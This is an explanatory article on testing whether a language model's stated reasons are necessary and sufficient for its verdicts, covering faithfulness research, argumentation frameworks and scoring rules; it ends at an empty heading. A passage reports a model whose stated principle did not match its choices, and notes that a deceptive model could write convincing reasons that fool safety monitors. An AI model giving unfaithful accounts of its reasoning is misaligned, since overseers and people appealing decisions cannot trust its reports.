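# Testing whether an AI system's stated reasons are necessary and sufficient for its verdict

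## Verdicts, stated reasons and three questions to ask of them

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can both write and judge text. Companies and researchers use these models to label comments as toxic or harmless, grade essays and pick the better of two answers. When asked for reasons, a model will give a list that is usually convincing, but its judgement may not depend on anything in that list. Researchers test this in two basic ways. They remove one reason and check whether the judgement stays the same, or they remove everything except that reason and check again. The ideas behind these tests come from logic, the theory of argument and the study of causes.

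Mothilal, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *Argument-Based Consistency in Toxicity Explanations of LLMs*, give a typical example. They asked Llama 3.3-70B, an open-weight model made by Meta, whether a sentence about Indiana Jones was toxic. In the sentence Jones sets out to beat the Nazis to the Ark and "kick as much Nazi ass as he can" on the way. The model answered that it did not consider the text toxic and gave three reasons, shortened here:

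1. The story takes place in a period when the Nazis are the villains, and most people recognise what they did as evil.
2. The line about kicking ass is a common idiom. It isn't hate speech or a call for violence against people because of who they are.
3. The tone fits an action-adventure story, with a hero fighting an evil organisation.

A model's *verdict* is the judgement it returns, which may be a label (as here), a score or a choice. A *stated reason* is a single consideration that the model gives for its verdict. Numbered items don't always correspond to separate reasons. Item 2 contains at least two considerations (it's an idiom, and it isn't hate speech), while items 1 and 3 both rely on the Nazis being the bad guys, even though the prompt asked for reasons that don't repeat each other. Anyone who wants to remove one reason therefore has to decide first what counts as one.

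### Necessary and sufficient reasons

A reason is *individually necessary* if the verdict would not hold without it, even with the other reasons in place. It is *individually sufficient* if the verdict would hold on that reason alone. A set of reasons is *jointly sufficient* if the verdict would hold on those reasons together, whether or not it would hold on any one of them.

*Does Reasoning Emerge?* (González and Nori, 2024) uses an example from arithmetic. A whole number is divisible by 6 exactly when it is divisible by both 2 and 3. Each condition is necessary, and the two together are sufficient, but neither is sufficient alone. For example, 9 is divisible by 3 but not by 6.

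That example is about numbers in general, but the question about a model's verdict concerns a single case. A comment can be toxic without containing a slur, so a slur isn't necessary for toxicity in general. But if a slur is the only thing wrong with a particular comment, the slur is necessary for that comment's toxic verdict, because without it there would be no reason to call the comment toxic. González and Nori also use a graded version of this idea. Their "probability of necessity" is the chance that an outcome would have been different without some condition, given that both in fact held. For divisibility by 3 as a condition of divisibility by 6, it is 1. Their "probability of sufficiency" is the chance that adding the condition would produce the outcome, given that both were in fact absent. In the same example it is about one half, because a number that becomes divisible by 3 becomes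 divisible by 6 only if it was already even.

Each definition has a matching test. In a *leave-one-out test*, you remove one reason and keep the rest. If the verdict changes, the reason was necessary. In a *keep-one-in test*, which Mothilal and colleagues call "hold-one-in", you keep one reason and remove the rest. If the verdict stays the same, the reason was sufficient.

Suppose a comment is toxic if it contains a slur, a threat or an insult, and non-toxic otherwise. A model calls one comment toxic because it contains a slur and because it contains a threat. Either reason alone is sufficient for that verdict. The model calls another comment non-toxic because it contains no slur, no threat and no insult. This verdict needs all three reasons, because without "no threat", for example, the other two leave open the possibility that the comment contains a threat and is therefore toxic.

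| | Toxic: a slur, a threat | Non-toxic: no slur, no threat, no insult |
|---|---|---|
| Leave one reason out | Verdict stands | Verdict falls |
| Keep only one reason | Verdict stands | Verdict falls |
| Is each reason necessary? | No | Yes |
| Is each reason sufficient? | Yes | No |
| Are the reasons jointly sufficient? | Yes | Yes |

The two columns mirror each other because negating an "or" gives an "and". The rule makes a comment toxic if it has a slur *or* a threat *or* an insult, so any one of these is enough. For a comment to be non-toxic, it must have no slur *and* no threat *and* no insult.

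Both cases follow an argument by Mothilal and colleagues about how reasons for toxicity ought to work. They point out that if a comment had to do harm in several ways at once to count as toxic, something plainly abusive could pass as clean because it wasn't also discriminatory. Their policy is sensible for a moderator, but others are possible. A moderator who adds up points might decide that three mild jibes make a comment toxic and two don't, which would make each jibe necessary for the toxic verdict. The non-toxic pattern is even less certain. The Indiana Jones verdict was non-toxic, and it's hard to see why it needs the remark about genre when the point about the idiom might be enough by itself. The table therefore shows what follows from one rule, and its entries could change under another.

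The slur and the threat are *redundant reasons*, meaning that each is sufficient for the verdict on its own, so removing just one doesn't change the verdict. Someone who ran only the leave-one-out test on the toxic comment might therefore conclude that neither mattered. The keep-one-in test corrects this mistake by showing that either one alone produces the verdict. More generally, if extra reasons for a verdict never undo it and one reason is sufficient, no other reason on the list can be necessary.

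Some reasons contribute to a verdict but are neither necessary nor sufficient for it, so both tests miss them. Suppose the rule also forbids publishing where a private person lives, and a comment contains a slur, a woman's full name and a street address. The name and the address together break the rule, but neither does alone. If the address is removed, the verdict is still toxic because of the slur. If only the address is kept, the verdict is no longer toxic. Yet the address and the name together would be enough for a toxic verdict without the slur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* explains that the philosopher J. L. Mackie called such a reason an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. Finding these reasons requires testing sets of reasons, and the number of sets grows quickly.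 Three reasons make seven non-empty sets, and ten make 1,023.

### Support, standing by a reason, and influence

So far "the verdict would stand" has been left vague on purpose. It can mean three different things, and people often run them together.

One question to ask of a stated reason is whether, if true, it supports the verdict. This is a question of logic, so you can answer it from the reason, the verdict and the rule, without running the model. One way to make the answer exact is to draw the reasons as an argument graph, a set of arguments joined by attack links and sometimes support links.

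The question can also be whether the model's later answers are consistent with the reason it gave. To test this, you show the model the comment and a single reason from its own list, and ask whether that reason alone is enough for the verdict.

The question can also be about cause and effect, namely whether the reason influenced the verdict. Answering this requires changing something and observing what happens, or looking inside the model, because reading the list or asking the model can't settle it.

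Philosophers draw a similar distinction between a reason for thinking something is so and a reason why it is so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with the sentence "If Solange was present, it was a good seminar." Solange may make seminars good by what she contributes, or she may be able to tell which ones will be good and attend those. In the second case, her presence is evidence of a good seminar but did not help make it good. Similarly, "It contains a threat" can be an excellent reason for the verdict "toxic" without having played any part in producing that verdict.

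People often act for reasons other than the ones they give. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a good reason for it, but this Chancellor is corrupt and introduces it because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. If asked, she will presumably cite child obesity every time. That reason supports the tax and she stands by it, but it isn't why she acted.

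*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which OpenAI's GPT-5.2 faced a traffic dilemma where going straight on kills four men and swerving kills four women. The model chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal, so it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, the principle still supported going straight on, but the model chose to swerve. Its choices killed the four men in both versions. The principle logically supports the original choice, but it doesn't seem to be what decided it. The model answered each version only once, so this could be chance, although Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

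A reason can also influence a verdict without supporting it. Suppose a model labels "I'm going to kill it on stage tonight" toxic because it contains the word "kill", and the label disappears when you delete the word. The reason influenced the verdict but doesn't support it, since the comment threatens nobody. In other cases, a reason has both support and influence, but the model doesn't confirm it when questioned. Suppose a comment does contain a threat, and deleting the threat flips the verdict, but when asked whether the threat alone is enough, the model replies that it needs another reason. A model that tends to pad its answers could easily do that.

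### Faithfulness, plausibility and self-consistency

The research literature uses three terms that are related to these questions but don't correspond to them one for one. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation reflects what produced the verdict. *Plausibility* is how convincing the explanation is to a human reader, regardless of what produced the verdict. *Self-consistency* is agreement among a model's outputs, such as its verdict, its reasons and its later answers about them.

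Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn against confusing faithfulness with plausibility. They give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that someone will reoffend, along with an explanation, and believes the explanation reflects how the model reached its prediction. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind for that judge. They also argue that people can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check wouldn't need the explanation. They want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any explanation loses something by simplifying.

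There are reasons to expect the two to diverge in language models. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, argue that training favours plausible explanations, because models learn from huge amounts of human writing and then from human feedback. Order also matters. In the Indiana Jones example, the prompt asked for the decision first, so the model had already written its verdict when it began its list. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that such an explanation comes from a further computation that starts from the finished answer, and nothing guarantees that this computation draws on whatever drove the decision. The model could invent a plausible explanation from the answer alone.

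An explanation's faithfulness depends on what it leaves out as well as on whether each reason it gives influenced the verdict. Mayne and colleagues illustrate this with two patients whose profiles differ only in age. A model gives them different verdicts on heart disease, so age made the difference. An explanation that cites chest pain and cholesterol might be right that both influenced the verdict and still be a poor account if it omits age.

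Self-consistency is easier to check than faithfulness because it requires only the model's outputs. It also proves less, since a model could give the same false account of itself every time. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that the tests researchers had been using for faithfulness measure only self-consistency, though this is still disputed. The terminology isn't settled either. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) defines faithfulness as the extent to which an explanation "reflects and is consistent with" the model's behavior when it answers, which combines the two ideas.

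### Who relies on stated reasons

One group monitors AI systems for safety, and some of its methods depend on reading a model's written reasoning to catch deceptive or otherwise problematic behaviour. Mayne and colleagues warn that these methods offer only "an illusion of transparency" if the reasoning is systematically unfaithful. Monitors therefore need to know whether the stated reasons influenced the verdict. Knowing that the reasons logically support the verdict is little help, because a deceptive model could write flawless arguments.

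People who appeal against a decision need reasons too. Under Article 17 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, a hosting service that removes or restricts someone's content must send that person a statement of reasons, including the grounds for the decision and the facts behind it. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the statement as a tool for understanding such decisions and potentially challenging them. The company has this duty whatever software it uses. But if a model made the decision and its stated reason had no influence on it, a user could refute that reason without addressing the real cause.

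Auditors work from the same statements. Online platforms must send theirs to a public database. *Trading nuance for scale?* (2025) describes this requirement as meant to shed light on often opaque moderation systems. The database does not include the posts, so an auditor who reads that a platform removed a comment for containing a threat can't delete the threat and run the system again. Researchers who want to do that must first obtain the comment, which they can request under Article 40 of the Act.

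## How attack and support between reasons decide a verdict

Once you decide which arguments count against which, you can work out on paper whether a list of reasons supports a verdict. Most formal work on this goes back to the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung. In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995), he wanted to give an exact account of an old saying, "The one who has the last word laughs best." He proposed that a statement is believable if someone can defend it successfully against the arguments that attack it.

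### Dung's argumentation framework

An argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which. Dung ignores everything else about the arguments, including what they say and whether they're true.

His example is a quarrel between two people whose countries are at war. One says that the other's government is blocking negotiations because it doesn't recognise his. The other replies that his government doesn't recognise hers either. These two arguments attack each other, so neither person can claim victory. Then the first speaker attacks the reply by adding that the other government is a terrorist government, which would justify refusing to recognise it. If the exchange stops there, the first speaker wins, but only because nobody has answered his last point.

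Three definitions make this precise:

- A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no argument in it attacks another argument in it, or itself.
- A set *defends* an argument if it attacks everything that attacks that argument. (Dung's phrase is that the argument is "acceptable with respect to" the set.)
- A set is *admissible* if it is conflict-free and defends all its members.

An *extension* is a set of arguments that someone could reasonably accept together, and there are several kinds. To build the *grounded extension*, you start with the set of arguments that nothing attacks, then keep adding the arguments that the growing set defends until there are no more to add. A *preferred extension* is an admissible set that you can't enlarge without losing admissibility. A *stable extension* is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it.

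Grounded, preferred and stable extensions can differ. In a standard example, one argument is that Nixon was a Quaker and therefore a pacifist, and the other is that he was a Republican and therefore not a pacifist. Each argument attacks the other, so there are two preferred extensions, each containing one argument, and both are stable. The grounded extension is empty, because each argument is attacked and only it can defend itself. A moderator would face the same structure if "he's joking" and "he means it" attacked each other and nothing else helped to interpret the comment. The grounded extension suits a cautious moderator, who would leave the question open.

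Some frameworks have no stable extension. In Dung's matchmaking example, three people each love the next one round in a circle, so any couple is open to attack from someone whom one of the partners prefers. Dung didn't consider this a fault in the framework, since such situations do occur. Every framework does have at least one preferred extension, though it may be empty. In *Can formal argumentative reasoning enhance LLMs performances?*, Castagna, Sassoon and Parsons (2024) computed the grounded extension and used a preferred one only when the grounded one was empty.

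All these problems arise only when attacks form a loop. Dung proved that if you can't follow attacks backwards forever, there is exactly one extension that is grounded, preferred and stable at once. In a finite graph, this condition means that there are no loops. Neither of the toxicity graphs below has a loop, so it makes no difference which kind of extension you compute.

### The two toxicity verdicts as graphs

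Under the earlier rule, a comment is toxic if it contains a slur, a threat or an insult. The rule therefore supplies three objections to the verdict "non-toxic": "it may contain a slur", "it may contain a threat" and "it may contain an insult". Each objection attacks the verdict, and each of the model's three stated reasons attacks one objection. For example, "it contains no slur" attacks "it may contain a slur". The verdict, objections and reasons make seven arguments, with six attacks between them.

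The verdict "toxic" needs a different graph, with four arguments and three attacks. A default presumption, "a comment is harmless unless someone shows otherwise", attacks the verdict. The model's two reasons, "it contains a slur" and "it contains a threat", each attack the presumption.

The grounded extension grows like this:

| Round | Non-toxic | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Empty | Empty |
| 1 | "No slur", "no threat", "no insult" | "A slur", "a threat" |
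| 2 | The same three reasons and the verdict | The same two reasons and the verdict |
| 3 | No change | No change |

In round 1 of the non-toxic case, only the three reasons enter the set, because nothing attacks them. The verdict can't enter yet because three objections attack it, and the set, which starts empty, attacks none of them. By round 2, the set contains reasons that attack every objection, so it defends the verdict, which enters. In round 3, only the objections are left, and they can't enter because nothing attacks the reasons that attack them.

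The toxic case takes the same number of rounds, but its verdict has only one attacker, which both reasons counter. The non-toxic verdict has three attackers, each countered by one reason. The toxic case corresponds to the "or" in the rule and the non-toxic case to the "and", and this difference determines what happens when a reason is removed.

The toxic graph doesn't work without the presumption. In Dung's framework an argument that nothing attacks is always accepted, so without the presumption "toxic" would be accepted for every comment, whether or not the model had given any reasons. The attack must also run only from the presumption to "toxic". If "toxic" attacked the presumption too, a comment with no reasons for either side would produce a mutual attack, as in the Nixon example, and the grounded extension would leave it undecided. With a one-way attack, the presumption wins by default.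 Whoever draws the graph therefore assigns the burden of proof by choosing the direction of the attack.

Acceptance also doesn't show that a reason is true. Suppose the model says "it contains no slur" about a comment that does contain one. The graph still accepts the non-toxic verdict, because nothing in it attacks the false reason. Then someone who reported the comment points to the third word and explains what it means. This new argument attacks "it contains no slur", and nothing attacks it, so it is accepted at round 1 along with the two other reasons. At round 2 it defends the objection "it may contain a slur", which is then accepted too. The verdict is never accepted, because the new argument, without attacking the verdict directly, has defeated the only argument that could have answered that objection.

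### Support links and numbers

Dung's framework has no links for support, so a reason can help a verdict only by attacking something that attacks the verdict. This is a roundabout way to represent "it contains a slur, so it's toxic". The framework also has no weights, so an unanswered objection defeats a verdict even when the objection is far-fetched.

A *bipolar* framework has support links as well as attack links. A *quantitative bipolar* framework also gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1, which is its weight before attacks and support change it. A rule then calculates each argument's final strength from its base score and the strengths of its attackers and supporters.

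One widely used rule is DF-QuAD, which Rago, Toni and colleagues introduced in *Discontinuity-Free Decision Support with Quantitative Argumentation Debates* (2016). Rago, Čyras and Toni, in *Adapting the DF-QuAD Algorithm to Bipolar Argumentation*, restate its formulas, which work in two steps. First you combine the supporters. Two supporters with strengths v₁ and v₂ have a combined strength of

v₁ + v₂ − v₁ × v₂

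and you combine a third supporter with that result in the same way, then a fourth. It's the formula for the chance that at least one of two independent events happens. You combine the attackers separately by the same formula. A side with no arguments counts as 0.

The second step moves the base score up or down. Call the base score b, the combined support s and the combined attack a. The final strength is

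- b + (1 − b) × (s − a) if support is stronger than attack,
- b − b × (a − s) otherwise.

The score moves from the base score part of the way to 1 if the support is stronger than the attack, or part of the way to 0 if the attack is stronger.

Suppose the verdict "toxic" has a base score of 0.5. Two reasons of strength 0.8 support it, and one argument of strength 0.3, such as "the speaker may be quoting someone", attacks it. The combined support is 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.96, and subtracting the attack leaves 0.66. The final strength of the verdict is 0.5 + (1 − 0.5) × 0.66 = 0.83.

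Turning that score into a label requires a cut-off, commonly 0.5. The base score can also represent the presumption of harmlessness. If the verdict starts at 0.2 instead of 0.5, the same three arguments raise it to about 0.73.

In a bigger graph, you start from the arguments that nothing attacks or supports and work inwards. Rago, Toni and colleagues give an example from engineering design, about whether a building's management system or its users should control a room's ventilation. One argument for the management system is that it saves energy, and another is that elderly occupants need simpler settings. Three arguments attack the point about elderly occupants: user controls are fairly simple, occupants who struggle will probably have carers, and the building is aimed at young professionals. If everything starts with a strength of 0.5, the three attackers reduce the elderly point to about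 0.06. The management system ends at 0.77, and nearly all of its rise from 0.5 comes from the energy saving. User control has one supporter and one attacker of equal strength, so it stays at 0.5.

The older QuAD algorithm gives the same figures here. However, if an option had very strong attackers and no supporters, adding one very weak supporter could raise its strength from 0 to a comparatively high value. DF-QuAD removes this jump, and the DF stands for "discontinuity-free".

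### Why the choice of rule matters

DF-QuAD has a peculiarity of its own. Potyka (2018), in *A Tutorial for Weighted Bipolar Argumentation with Continuous Dynamical Systems*, points out that its totals saturate. Once one supporter has strength 1, the combined support is 1, and further supporters add nothing. His alternative, quadratic energy semantics, adds strengths up instead. The "energy" E at an argument is the sum of its supporters' strengths minus the sum of its attackers' strengths. Since E can be larger than 1, the rule squeezes it with

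h = E² / (1 + E²)

and h then takes the place of the difference between support and attack in DF-QuAD's second step. Potyka describes it as a physical system in which supporters push an argument's strength towards 1, attackers push it towards 0, and gravity pulls it back to its base score.

In the toxic example E is 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 1.3, so h is 1.69 / 2.69, or about 0.63, and the final strength is about 0.81. That's close to DF-QuAD's 0.83. With other numbers the two rules come apart:

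| What bears on a verdict with base score 0.5 | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|
| Two supporters of 0.8, one attacker of 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| One supporter of 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Two supporters of 1 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| One supporter of 0.9, three attackers of 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.46 |

The last row is the worrying one because the same comment, reasons and weights lead to opposite verdicts. Suppose the supporter is "it contains a threat" and the attackers are three weak excuses: the speaker may be joking, the two people may be friends, and the line may be a quotation. With a cut-off of 0.5, the comment is toxic under DF-QuAD and non-toxic under quadratic energy.

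There are more than two such rules. In *Extending Modular Semantics for Bipolar Weighted Argumentation*, Potyka (2019) takes an argument with a base score of 0.9 and attacks it with ten others, also at 0.9. Quadratic energy reduces the argument's score to 0.012, while another published rule, the Euler-based semantics, leaves it at 0.811. Potyka thinks enough evidence should be able to bring a score arbitrarily close to 0 or 1, which the Euler-based rule does not allow.

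Choosing between DF-QuAD and quadratic energy is harder because they fit different policies. DF-QuAD suits a moderator who thinks one clear threat settles the matter, while quadratic energy is closer to the practice of one who adds up points. The choice should be explicit because it influences whether a second strong reason has any effect, and a leave-one-out test can't detect a reason that has none. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) describes a claim-checking tool that uses language models and offers both rules, along with the Euler-based one, in its settings menu. Two users could therefore check the same claim against the same arguments and get different answers.

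Potyka's tutorial suggests setting base scores from track records. An expert who was right five times and wrong twice gets 5/7, or a bit less if you add some imaginary cases so that a short record doesn't count for too much. A model's stated reasons have no track record, so ArgLLM-App bases each argument's score on the model's reported confidence in it.

Asking a language model to rate arguments tends to produce similar scores. Alfano, Greco and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics*, asked Qwen2.5 7B, a small open-weight model made by Alibaba, to rate the seven arguments in a debate about a carbon tax. All of them scored 0.8 or 0.9. One of the 0.9s went to "we cannot ignore the immediate economic reality for the people of Birmingham and beyond", which is hardly an argument. The researchers then adjusted each score by how predictable the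 argument's words were to the model, given the debate so far. The scores spread out, and the Birmingham line dropped to 0.40. The adjustment is clever, but predictable wording isn't the same as a good reason, since clichés are very predictable too.

### From a list of reasons to a graph

The examples so far came with graphs, but a model's answer is a few sentences of prose, and someone has to turn it into arguments and links. This task, called *argument mining*, involves splitting the text into separate arguments and then deciding, for each pair, whether one attacks the other, supports it or does neither.

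Cutting the text into separate reasons can be difficult even when the model has numbered them, because a single item can hold two, as one did in the Indiana Jones list. It's harder still in ordinary prose. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (2026) tested such a system with and without the correct cuts supplied. The system performed substantially better with them, which suggests that finding the arguments was the main bottleneck. Training a model for this one job seems to help a lot. Alfano and colleagues used a specially trained model that scored 0.92 against human annotators on the F1 scale, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both misses and false alarms.

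Links have a direction, so a labeller has to check each pair both ways. "It contains a threat" supports "it's toxic", but the reverse isn't true. Contradiction is harder to handle because it runs both ways, and two statements that attack each other bring back the problem in the Nixon example. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (Han, Xiong and Ma, 2026) avoids this for pieces of evidence by scoring each one for credibility. When two pieces contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the less credible one, and a tie produces no attack. Attacks then can't form a loop, but the outcome depends on the credibility scores.

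### How reliably language models label the links

Prompted language models have been reasonably good at telling support from attack for a while. Gorur, Rago and Toni found in *Can Large Language Models perform Relation-based Argument Mining?* (2024) that Llama-2 and Mistral significantly outperformed the best earlier system across ten datasets.

Accuracy in the 2026 figures depends heavily on the task. In *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification*, Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.2 arguments from online debate sites and asked whether each was for or against a given claim. It was right 91.9% of the time. Its accuracy was 78.0% on sentences about topics such as abortion and nuclear energy, where "no argument" was a third option. Some of that drop may come from the human labels, since the annotators didn't always agree. The models also had trouble with implicit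 criticism, and their answers shifted with the wording of the prompt. Asking in several wordings and taking a vote typically raised accuracy by a few percentage points.

Both of those tasks compare an argument with a thesis. Building a graph also requires comparing arguments with each other, and the results there are worse. In *From Argument Components to Graphs*, Baba and Chudziak (2026) tested models on 2,407 pairs from 80 student essays in which people had already marked the arguments and links. Each pair had to be labeled as support, attack or none. With a plain prompt, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had an F1 score of 0.62 for support and 0.34 for attack. The researchers then had two copies of the model argue for different labels, with the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge. This debate worked best when limited to the 14% of pairs where the model was unsure, but the F1 score for attack was still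 only 0.43. Debating every pair gave worse results than asking Gemini 2.5 Pro directly.

Only 42 of the pairs were attacks, so a few answers could change that score a lot. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Still, weakness on attacks matters because attack is the only kind of link in Dung's framework.

Alfano and colleagues tried a different improvement. They read off the probabilities Qwen gave to "attack", "support" and "unrelated" instead of having it write down a label and a strength. They drew a link only when "attack" or "support" alone had a probability above 0.5. The link's strength was that probability minus the combined probability of the other two options, so a probability of 0.8 gave a strength of 0.6.

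They had no human labels to compare with, so they relied on the fact that debaters rarely attack their own arguments or support their opponents'. Plain prompting did badly on this check across ten short debates. For example, it labeled one speaker's point that a carbon tax raises costs as an attack on his own line about economic reality.

| | Plain prompting | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Attack links that join two arguments by the same speaker | 17.75% | 7.17% |
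| Support links that join arguments by different speakers | 14.93% | 1.08% |

The check behind this apparently big improvement is flawed. The prompt told the model who had made each argument, so a labeller that ignored the arguments and used only the speakers' names would get a perfect score. Both methods also linked roughly four out of five possible pairs, whereas most pairs in the student essays had no link. The check is also no use for a model's stated reasons, because they all have the same author.

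Reading the probabilities may still be the better method, because it shows how sure the model is about each link, so a person can check the doubtful ones. But these ten debates don't establish that the method labels links correctly.

Another model can review the graph for bad links, but it can also make mistakes. Bąba and Chudziak (2026) tested this in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, using Gemini 3.7 Flash and 112 short texts whose graphs people had already drawn. The model found nearly all the structural faults the researchers planted, such as a link to an argument that didn't exist, but it also flagged 11 of the 112 correct graphs as faulty. For about 6% of the correct graphs, it gave a different verdict when shown the same graph again. In some cases it mistook a premise that blocks an argument for one that supports it, which is a mistake the review is meant to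 catch.

An ordinary program can find the structural faults without error in about a millisecond, but it can't tell whether an attack should have been a support. Bąba and Chudziak note that systems that compute verdicts from graphs built by a model never check this.

### What one wrong link does

Small labelling error rates add up quickly. The non-toxic graph has seven arguments and therefore 42 ordered pairs. A labeller that got each pair right 98% of the time, independently of the others, would get the whole graph right only about 43% of the time. You can avoid most of that risk here because the rule fixes the objections in advance, so the labeller only has to say which objection each reason answers. An open-ended question like "which of these two essays is better?" has no such rule.

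Many wrong links do no harm, but one can be enough to reverse a verdict. In the DF-QuAD example, if the labeller marks one of the two supporters with strength 0.8 as an attacker, the combined support falls to 0.8 and the combined attack rises to 0.86. The final strength then drops from 0.83 to 0.47, and the comment is no longer judged toxic. In the non-toxic graph, a missing link between "it contains no threat" and "it may contain a threat" leaves that objection undefeated. The verdict then fails even though the model gave every reason the verdict needed.

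Those mistakes are detectable because they make the graph's verdict differ from the model's. Mistakes that don't change the verdict are worse because they are harder to notice. Suppose the labeller misses the link from "it contains a threat" to the presumption of harmlessness. The slur still defeats the presumption, so the verdict is still "toxic". But anyone who runs a leave-one-out test on the graph will find that removing the slur changes the verdict, and will report that the slur was necessary when the threat would have been enough.

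## When a reason is necessary or sufficient in an argument graph

Once you trust a graph, you can test a reason without going back to the model. You delete the reason, recompute the verdict and see whether it has changed. AnneMarie Borg and Floris Bex defined necessary and sufficient arguments without deleting anything, using Dung's admissible sets. The two approaches usually, but not always, give the same answer.

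### Borg and Bex's definitions

Borg and Bex (2020), in *Necessary and Sufficient Explanations in Abstract Argumentation*, call an argument X relevant to an argument A if a chain of attacks leads from X to A and X doesn't attack itself. Now suppose that A is an accepted argument:

- A set of arguments is *sufficient* for A if all its members are relevant to A, none of them attacks another, and the set defends A against everything that attacks it, whether directly or through a chain.
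- An argument is *necessary* for A if it is relevant to A and every admissible set that contains A contains it too.

*Minimality, necessity and sufficiency for argumentation and explanation* (Borg and Bex, 2024) states explicitly that a sufficient set must also defend its own members. Without that condition, an already refuted reason could pass as sufficient.

They also proved that the arguments necessary for accepting A are exactly those that belong to every sufficient set. Adding A to a sufficient set gives an admissible set, so if some sufficient set lacks an argument, you can accept A without that argument, and it isn't necessary. Conversely, every admissible set that contains A also contains a sufficient set, made up of the members that defend A. An argument that belongs to every sufficient set therefore belongs to every admissible set containing A, so it is necessary.

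You can find the necessary reasons by listing the sufficient sets and seeing which reasons appear in all of them. If two of the sets have no reasons in common, no reason is necessary.

### An example with seven arguments

In Borg and Bex's 2020 example, seven arguments attack each other like this:

- B attacks A.
- C and E both attack B.
- C and D attack each other.
- F attacks E.
- F and G attack each other.

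Argument A has only one direct attacker, B. C attacks B, and it also attacks D, the only argument that attacks C, so {C} is sufficient for A. E attacks B as well, but F attacks E, and E doesn't attack F. G does, so {E, G} is also sufficient. Both sets are *minimal*, meaning that neither contains a smaller sufficient set. They share no members, so no argument is necessary for A.

C and E attack B, only D attacks C, and only F attacks E. Every sufficient set for B must therefore contain both D and F, so both are necessary. B is like the non-toxic verdict, which holds only if every objection is answered, whereas A has alternative defences, like the toxic verdict.

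The 2020 paper mistakenly lists {E} as sufficient for A. Borg and Bex prove in the same paper that every sufficient set is admissible, and {E} isn't, because nothing in it attacks F. In the 2024 version they dropped G and let E and F attack each other, so E can defend itself and {E} is sufficient.

A moderator could easily make the same mistake by treating "He has threatened her before" as enough to rule out a joke. If someone replies that the earlier threat came from another man with the same name, the reason isn't enough to rule out a joke until someone answers that reply.

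### Why an argument is not accepted

Borg and Bex give separate definitions for arguments that aren't accepted. The seven-argument graph has four preferred extensions: {A, C, E, G}, {A, C, F}, {A, D, E, G} and {B, D, F}. A belongs to three of them, so a cautious person who accepts only arguments that appear in all four won't accept A.

A set is sufficient for A's failure if it contains a direct attacker of A, or an indirect attacker together with any other arguments its attack needs to succeed. {B} is sufficient, and so is {D, F}, because D defeats C and F defeats E, which leaves B undefeated. D alone isn't sufficient, since E could still defeat B.

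For necessity, Borg and Bex use deletion instead. An argument is necessary for A's failure if deleting it would make A accepted. Deleting B leaves A with no attackers. Deleting D leaves C with no attackers, so C defeats B and A belongs to every preferred extension. Deleting F has the same effect through E. B, D and F are therefore all necessary.

But {B} is sufficient, and it contains neither D nor F. The rule that every necessary argument lies in every sufficient set fails here because "sufficient" is defined on the assumption that you accept the members of the set, and you can accept B only with the help of D and F. The rule is safe for explaining why a verdict stands, but explaining why one failed requires checking each deletion.

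### Complaints to the Netherlands Police

The Netherlands Police uses argument-based software to help process complaints about online trade fraud, such as a parcel that never arrives. Borg and Bex tried their definitions on a version of it, with rules slightly different from the real ones. Under the Dutch Criminal Code, fraud involves deception, so a seller who merely fails to deliver hasn't committed it. Their rules give three routes to each conclusion:

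| Usually fraud | Usually not fraud |
|---|---|
| The buyer paid, and the goods came but are fake | The buyer didn't pay |
| The buyer paid, nothing came, and the seller gave no contact details | The buyer paid, and the goods don't seem fake |
| The buyer paid, nothing came, and the seller's contact details were false | The buyer paid and nothing came, but the seller's contact details are real, so the parcel may still arrive |

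Borg and Bex put every possible answer and its opposite into one graph, so that it covers all complaints at once. The graph has 20 arguments and 35 preferred extensions, 10 with an argument for fraud and 25 with an argument against. Few people who file a complaint would want to read through all the extensions, and the necessary and sufficient reasons are much shorter. The only fact necessary for "fraud" is that the buyer paid. No fact is necessary for "not fraud", but "the buyer didn't pay" is sufficient by itself.

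No single argument is necessary for fraud, because any one of the three arguments for it is sufficient. But all three share the premise "the buyer paid", which Borg and Bex found by comparing the premises of the sufficient sets instead of the arguments. Stated reasons can share a premise too. In the Indiana Jones list, items 1 and 3 both relied on the Nazis being the villains. If you delete either item, the other still supplies that premise, so both items could appear unnecessary in a leave-one-out test even if the verdict depended entirely on the premise.

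Borg and Bex also warn that you can't always delete one argument by itself. If you delete "the seller didn't deliver", you also lose the arguments that conclude from it that the parcel will never come. A model's second reason may likewise depend on its first, in which case removing the first also removes the second.

I would quarrel with one choice.

Their list of the shortest sufficient sets for fraud includes only the first two routes, which need three facts each. It leaves out the route through false contact details, which needs four, so a buyer whose seller gave a false phone number wouldn't find that case on the list. A list of the minimal sets in the earlier sense, those with no smaller sufficient set inside them, would include all three routes.

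### Removing reasons from the toxicity graphs

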